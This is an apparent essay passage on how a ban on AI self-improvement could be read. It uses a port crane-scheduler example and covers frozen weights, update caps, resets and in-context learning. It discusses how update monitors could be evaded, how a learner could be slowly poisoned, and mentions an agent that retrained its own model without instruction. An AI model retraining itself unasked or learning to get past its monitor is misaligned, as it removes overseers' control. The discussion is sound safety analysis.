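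The software rejects any version with a sensitivity below 65% and refers a version for clinical review if its sensitivity falls more than 1.5 points below a fixed reference of 72.3%. One version, trained on data that included contaminated records, scored 70.2%. This was 2.1 points below the reference, so the software referred it for review. Another version, trained on badly corrupted data, scored 42.8%, and the software rejected it. The software also raised an alarm about the version already in use, which had failed on the same data, so keeping that version was not a safe alternative.

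The researchers created these faults to trigger particular decisions, and they describe the thresholds as illustrative. The experiment therefore shows that a manufacturer can turn a change plan into automatic rules, but it does not show that these rules would keep patients safe.

### From medical devices to general AI

Under medical device law, a product can have a bounded purpose and still change its weights. The IDAIS statement did not specify how large a change must be to need human approval, and device law offers one answer. In the United States, a company needs authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and the FDA can grant a single authorisation for a series of similar updates.

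Measuring performance is easier for a device that does one thing. The manufacturer of a patient monitor can compare its alarms with what happened to the patients and calculate two or three figures that capture most of what matters. A general-purpose assistant does too many things for any short list of figures to cover. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images.

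Even narrow devices can get worse without anyone noticing. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 incident reports on 823 AI devices, which concluded that the FDA's reporting system was insufficient for assessing the devices' safety. The system collects reports of individual incidents, and a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as one. Approval in advance therefore relies on the manufacturer to keep measuring the device's performance after release.

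The manufacturer also designs the changes. Even if updates are automatic, it chooses the update rule and the limits before the device goes on sale. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes an authorised plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". SEAL writes new training material for every passage, and Irregular's agent decided for itself to retrain its model, so nobody could have listed their updates in advance. A manufacturer could at most specify what such a system may change and which tests each update must pass. The FDA might well reject such an open-ended plan, because the agency asks for a limited number of specific changes.

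## Which updates each reading of the ban allows

Unlike a device maker's change plan, the ban on self-improvement doesn't list the updates it covers, and most of its proponents wrote before anyone had built a system like Composer or SEAL. Its wording supports at least five readings, which conflict on almost every kind of update engineers now use. Authors state only one of these readings outright, and the others are inferences from the reasons given for the ban.

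### Five readings

The strictest reading freezes all weights while the system is in use. The deployed system then stays identical to the tested one, and its representations stay as they were when its builders last examined them. This is stricter than Arbital's description of known-algorithm AIs, which may be "very weakly self-modifying". That description does not mention weights, so counting a gradient step as self-modification is an inference.

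A capability ceiling would let the weights change as long as the system becomes no more capable than its task requires. This is the reading that authors give. According to Arbital, designers could in principle limit a task-directed AGI's power to "only the level required" for its tasks, and Yudkowsky's car-painting AI should not want to improve itself beyond what the job needs. The ceiling is meant to prevent abilities that nobody planned or tested.

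A reset rule would forbid any change that outlasts the task. No author offers this as the meaning of the ban, but it follows from Arbital's account, in which a task takes limited space, time and effort, and every process inside the AI must be limited in the same way. Learning meets that requirement if it ends with the task, but not if it accumulates over years of tasks.

The ban could also cover only changes that the system chooses or writes itself. This reading addresses the fear that a planning system will seek more ability, which helps with almost any goal, or will remove a safeguard, as the broomstick might drop its 0.95 threshold. The IDAIS statement is similar but stricter, because it requires human approval and assistance. If a script updates the weights every night, the system has not chosen the updates, but no human has approved each one.

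The most permissive reading requires only that the update rule, the procedure that turns data into a weight change, stay fixed, so that people still know what the algorithm is. The closest thing to a statement of this reading is the comment on Arbital that gradient descent, even if someone calls it self-improvement, does not change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it.

### Thirty days of crane scheduling

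Suppose a port uses a system for thirty days to decide each morning which crane unloads which ship, and in what order. To do this, the system has to predict how long a crane takes to move one container. The tested checkpoint predicts 120 seconds, but this port's cranes are old and average 150. On a ship that needs 1,000 moves from one crane, the 30-second error adds up to more than eight hours.

Let the system correct its estimate with one gradient step a day on the squared error. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step closes half the gap. The supplier could let it learn in four ways:

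- It adapts to each day's data and resets at night. The estimate rises from 120 to 135 every day and never gets further.
- It learns across the month and resets at the end. The estimate goes to 135, 142.5, 146.25 and so on, and is within a second of 150 after five days.
- It learns across customers. If the supplier also serves a port with new cranes that take 90 seconds, and the two ports take turns updating one shared estimate, it ends up swinging between 130 and 110 and suits neither. A large model could learn to tell the ports apart, and then each customer would benefit from the other's experience.
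- It retrains itself when its schedules fail. It might double the learning rate and reach 150 in a single step. From then on its estimate always equals the latest day's average, so a breakdown that pushed one day's average to 300 would make it plan the next day as if every move took five minutes.

The readings sort these four as follows:

| May the system do this? | Freeze | Capability ceiling | Reset rule | No self-chosen updates | Fixed update rule |
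|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt each day, then reset | No | If only scheduling improves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learn for the month, then reset | No | If only scheduling improves | If the month is one task | Yes | Yes |
| Learn across customers | No | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain itself when it fails | No | Up to what the job needs | Only with a reset | No | Depends on what it changes |

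The freeze rules out all four, because even a daily adapter changes the weights that produce the schedule.

Under the reset rule, how long the system may keep learning depends on what the port ordered. It may learn throughout a month if the port ordered a month of scheduling, but if the port ordered thirty daily schedules, it breaks the rule every night by carrying what it learned into the next day. A supplier can therefore extend the permitted learning period by writing a longer contract. Learning across customers breaks the rule under either order, because what the system learned at this port stays in the weights after the contract ends.

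The capability ceiling most easily allows updates to the system that fails, because that system lacks an ability the job requires. Updates that add knowledge of other ports are harder to justify. The supplier could argue that experience at other ports is what makes the schedule good at this one, and the port could not settle the argument from the ban's wording.

Under the fixed-rule reading, a system may retrain itself as long as it leaves the update rule θ' = T(θ, D; λ) as the engineers set it. It can choose when to run the training procedure T and on which data D. It can't double the learning rate, because that changes λ, or edit its weights directly, as Fan and colleagues had a model do, because that bypasses T. Irregular's agent broke the rule against self-chosen updates by retraining its own model without an instruction to do so, but an agent that did the same with an unmodified training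 script would satisfy the fixed-rule reading.

### Gaps in the readings

Taken literally, the freeze forbids some ordinary computation. Liu and colleagues showed that many layers that appear to train themselves as they process input are a form of linear attention, so a scheduler built from them might break the rule just by processing the day's list of ships. A workable freeze would have to apply between runs. Everything the system loads at the start of a run would have to match the tested checkpoint, and the system would have to discard everything it computed during the run when it ends.

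The capability ceiling needs a measure of surplus capability. Let c be the system's score on some ability before an update, c' its score afterwards, and n the score that the job needs. A natural rule is to allow the update only if

c' ≤ max(c, n)

for every ability. Suppose the job needs a scheduling score of 90 and the update raises the score from 80 to 88. That is fine. But suppose the same update also raises the system's score at routing trucks from 60 to 67. The job involves no trucks, so n is 0 and the update fails.

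Such spillovers are normal because, as Yudkowsky points out, a general system has no separate module for each subject. If the ceiling applied to every ability, it would therefore forbid most useful updates. Evaluators could apply it only to a short list of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens. That seems workable, but it doesn't protect against abilities they left off the list. It also misses harm that requires no new ability, such as when an update weakens the system's refusals without changing any capability score.

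A reset rule doesn't limit how much ability a system can gain between resets. If the crane scheduler picked up a dangerous ability on the third day, the port could run it for another 27 days without breaking the rule.

The two remaining readings share a weakness, because both allow slow drift under a rule that engineers chose and never changed. Suppose the update signal is containers moved per hour, and cranes move more containers when they work closer together. Each night the rule shrinks the gap the system leaves between neighbouring cranes by 1%. After thirty nights, a gap of 20 metres has shrunk to 14.8 metres, although the system chose none of the updates and the rule stayed the same.

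A fixed update rule does not determine what the system learns, because that depends on the data and the update signal. The same gradient step that corrects a crane's timing can just as easily train a model to write insecure code. However, a fixed rule does let an investigator reproduce the result from a complete log.

It is also not always clear what counts as a self-chosen update. A scheduler that never gives heavy containers to crane 4 will get no data on how crane 4 handles them. Its actions have determined its training data, as Composer's did, even though it did not choose the data. A rule that forbade all such influence would forbid learning from experience altogether, so in practice the line has to be drawn at write access, meaning who can start the training, select from the logs, or alter the files.

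### Learning inside fixed weights

All five readings are about weights or the rule that changes them, but a trained network may contain its own learning procedure, which runs whenever the network reads a prompt and changes no weights.

Dherin and colleagues give an exact example, building on work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues. Their example can reproduce the one-weight network's first step, in which training on the input 2 with the right answer 3 changed the output for the input 5 from 5 to 7.

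A frozen attention layer can get from 5 to 7 by reading the example in its prompt. It represents the example as (2, 3) and the question as (5, 0). Its fixed weights turn an example with input x into the key (−0.2x, 0), where 0.2 is the old learning rate of 0.1 times the 2 in the gradient. The calculation has three steps:

1. The query (5, 0) meets the key (−0.4, 0), and their match is 5 × (−0.4) = −2.
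2. The layer adds −2 times the example to the question: (5, 0) − 2 × (2, 3) = (1, −6).
3. A fixed output stage subtracts the second number from the first: 1 − (−6) = 7.

Without the example in the prompt, the same layer returns 5 − 0 = 5. If the prompt holds several examples, the layer adds up their contributions, which amounts to one gradient step on all of them together. Freezing the weights does not stop this system from learning, and an inspector who compared the weights before and after the prompt was processed would find them identical.

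This is an existence proof that uses hand-picked weights and a simplified form of attention, so it does not show that real models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. But the broader result, that a prompt has the same effect on a given token as some change to the weights, holds for realistic designs. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves it for a block modelled on Google's Gemma, provided certain internal values are not zero.

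This matters at the port because the records are short. If the cranes make 2,000 moves a day and each takes 15 tokens to record, the log is 30,000 tokens a day and 900,000 a month, which fits in a million-token prompt. A frozen scheduler could therefore read the whole month's log and use it to correct its timing, which is most of what the month-long learner was for.

Supporters of a freeze can reasonably answer that the learning procedure inside the network is part of the tested checkpoint. Evaluators can examine it by giving the model long prompts, and it will still be the same procedure on day 30. What the model learns also doesn't last by itself. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, everything learned in context vanishes when the conversation ends, like the experiences of a patient who cannot form new memories. The operator can also read the log, delete a false entry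 and run the model again.

However, if the ban is meant to ensure that people know the learning algorithm, freezing the weights could work against that aim by shifting learning from explicit gradient steps to a procedure inside the network. A gradient step can be written on one line. The internal procedure is a by-product of training that nobody wrote, and interpretability researchers can describe only parts of it.

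### The case for a full freeze

A freeze on weight updates is easy to check. When evaluators finish their tests, the operator computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file does. Anyone can recompute the hash later and compare the two, without understanding the network. IDAIS wants developers to demonstrate convincingly that they will not cross a red line, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A matching hash is about as close to proof as this field gets that the weights have not changed, although the inspector must also make sure that the machine is running the hashed file and not a private copy.

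Freezing the weights also preserves the value of the evaluators' work. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single base model that does not change. If the weights are frozen, nobody has to find out which of those techniques still work after an update.

I find a third argument the most persuasive. According to Yudkowsky, the safest way to limit an AI is "don't run the search", rather than running it and trying to make sure it returns the right answer. Training is a search through possible weights. Under a bounded exception, the port runs that search every night, subject to caps and tests. Under a freeze, it never runs the search and doesn't need to keep the training software on site.

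A freeze does not have to stop progress either, because Drexler's division between development and use allows the supplier to collect logs from every port and train a better scheduler for the next contract.

Each of these points has a reply. The fingerprint covers only the weights, so the operator also has to freeze or watch any notes and files that affect the system's behaviour. Test results for a fixed model also go out of date when the world changes. If the port installs new cranes on day 10, the scheduler will still be the system that evaluators approved, but its timings will be wrong. The successor may arrive after the thirty days are over.

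The most serious objection is that a freeze makes AI less useful, so people will abandon the freeze. A commenter on Arbital puts the ban in the same category as any plan to build inefficient AI and then coordinate to stop others from using something better. The commenter considers such plans "clearly doomed" unless the world becomes convinced that the situation is extraordinarily dire. The person who replied on the same page concedes that the ban matters only if self-improvement offers no huge advantage at the point where powerful AI becomes possible, so that a well-funded organisation, perhaps with a lead in algorithms, can do without it. MIRI did not restrict its own research to designs without self-improvement, partly because nobody knew whether those designs could reach powerful AI first.

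The strength of the objection depends on how far a frozen system with good notes falls behind, and researchers disagree about that. For the crane scheduler the gap is probably small, because a fact like "Cranes here take about 150 seconds per move" fits in one line of text. A freeze, once established, could also hold better than the commenter expects. The essay *angles of attack for continual learning safety* argues that developers who start with readable memories will build tools around them, share them between agents and use them to find bugs, which makes a later switch to learning in the weights harder. It compares this with models' readable reasoning, which is now protected by its business value.

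Where notes are not enough, operators will press for an update at the worst moment. A port operator with ships queuing outside will not wait for the next tested version. If the supplier has no approved way to update the scheduler, its engineers may retrain it overnight on whatever data they have.

### The case for a bounded exception

A bounded exception, set in advance, would cover that night. The system could learn during the job on five conditions: a fixed update rule, data from the task only, a cap on the total change, a reset at the end, and no write access for the system itself. At the port, a separate service would train an adapter on the port's crane logs each night and delete the adapter after thirty days.

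Each condition limits risks that the others leave open. A model updated under a fixed rule can drift only as far as the cap allows, and only until the reset. The cap also limits the large temporary gain that a reset rule would permit. Excluding other customers' data prevents unwanted behavior learned at one port from spreading to the rest.

The exception also requires far less human effort than approving every update. Another commenter on Arbital objects that a system that needs people for every medium-term or long-term decision will quickly become impractical. A supplier with twelve ports and nightly updates would need 360 approvals a month. Under the exception, someone approves the plan once, much as the FDA approves a change plan, and then checks that the updates stay within it.

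If the update rule is fixed, evaluators can try it out before the contract begins, which they couldn't do with a system that writes its own updates. They can run the rule on each of the past twelve months of logs and test the twelve schedulers that result. This is a small version of what Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend, according to *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, which is to evaluate how a learning system behaves over time and not just a frozen snapshot.

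Rehearsals can't prepare the system for everything, since the thirteenth month may bring a storm or a strike unlike anything in the logs. Someone may also falsify the data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an attacker could feed harmful examples to a learning system one at a time, which is much harder to detect than a batch. As a partial defence, the essay suggests withholding each update until a monitor has approved the output behind it, so that the system never learns from a schedule the monitor rejected. The monitor should keep its own weights fixed, and the learner must not train on the monitor's scores, since that would teach it how to get past the monitor.

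The cap is the weakest of the five conditions, because distance in weights is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes an alternative that limits the difference in outputs while the system runs. The learner and the tested checkpoint run side by side. The system computes the KL divergence between them at each decision, this time averaged over the learner's choices, and adds it to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the checkpoint takes over.

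For example, suppose the checkpoint picks each of two cranes 50% of the time, while the learner picks one of them 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. With a threshold of 1, the learner can depart from the checkpoint in this way five times, and the sixth hands control back. Ideally, the learner will save its departures for the decisions where its experience matters most. The essay leaves open whether this is among the most promising ideas. One drawback is that correcting a wrong estimate of a crane's speed uses up the allowance just as fast as learning to crowd the cranes together.

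Defenders of a full freeze will object that the exception replaces one rule with five, each with a number or definition that somebody can relax. If updates reach the cap on day 12, a supplier with a paying customer has a reason to raise it. "Task data" can come to include weather reports, then shipping news, then emails from the port's staff. Checking also becomes harder, because the fingerprint changes every night and the inspector must verify a log of updates instead of one file. These are good objections, and they may be decisive for a system that could do great harm within a month, since a reset on day 30 would come too late. They matter much less for a crane scheduler, which can do limited damage and is supervised by people who can see the cranes.

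Even if the port renews the contract on day 31, the exception requires the supplier to delete an adapter that has learned the right timing and start again from 120 seconds. The supplier can record the figure of 150 in a note, which evaluators can read and check. But some of what a larger model learned in the month will not fit in a note, and the supplier will want to keep that most.
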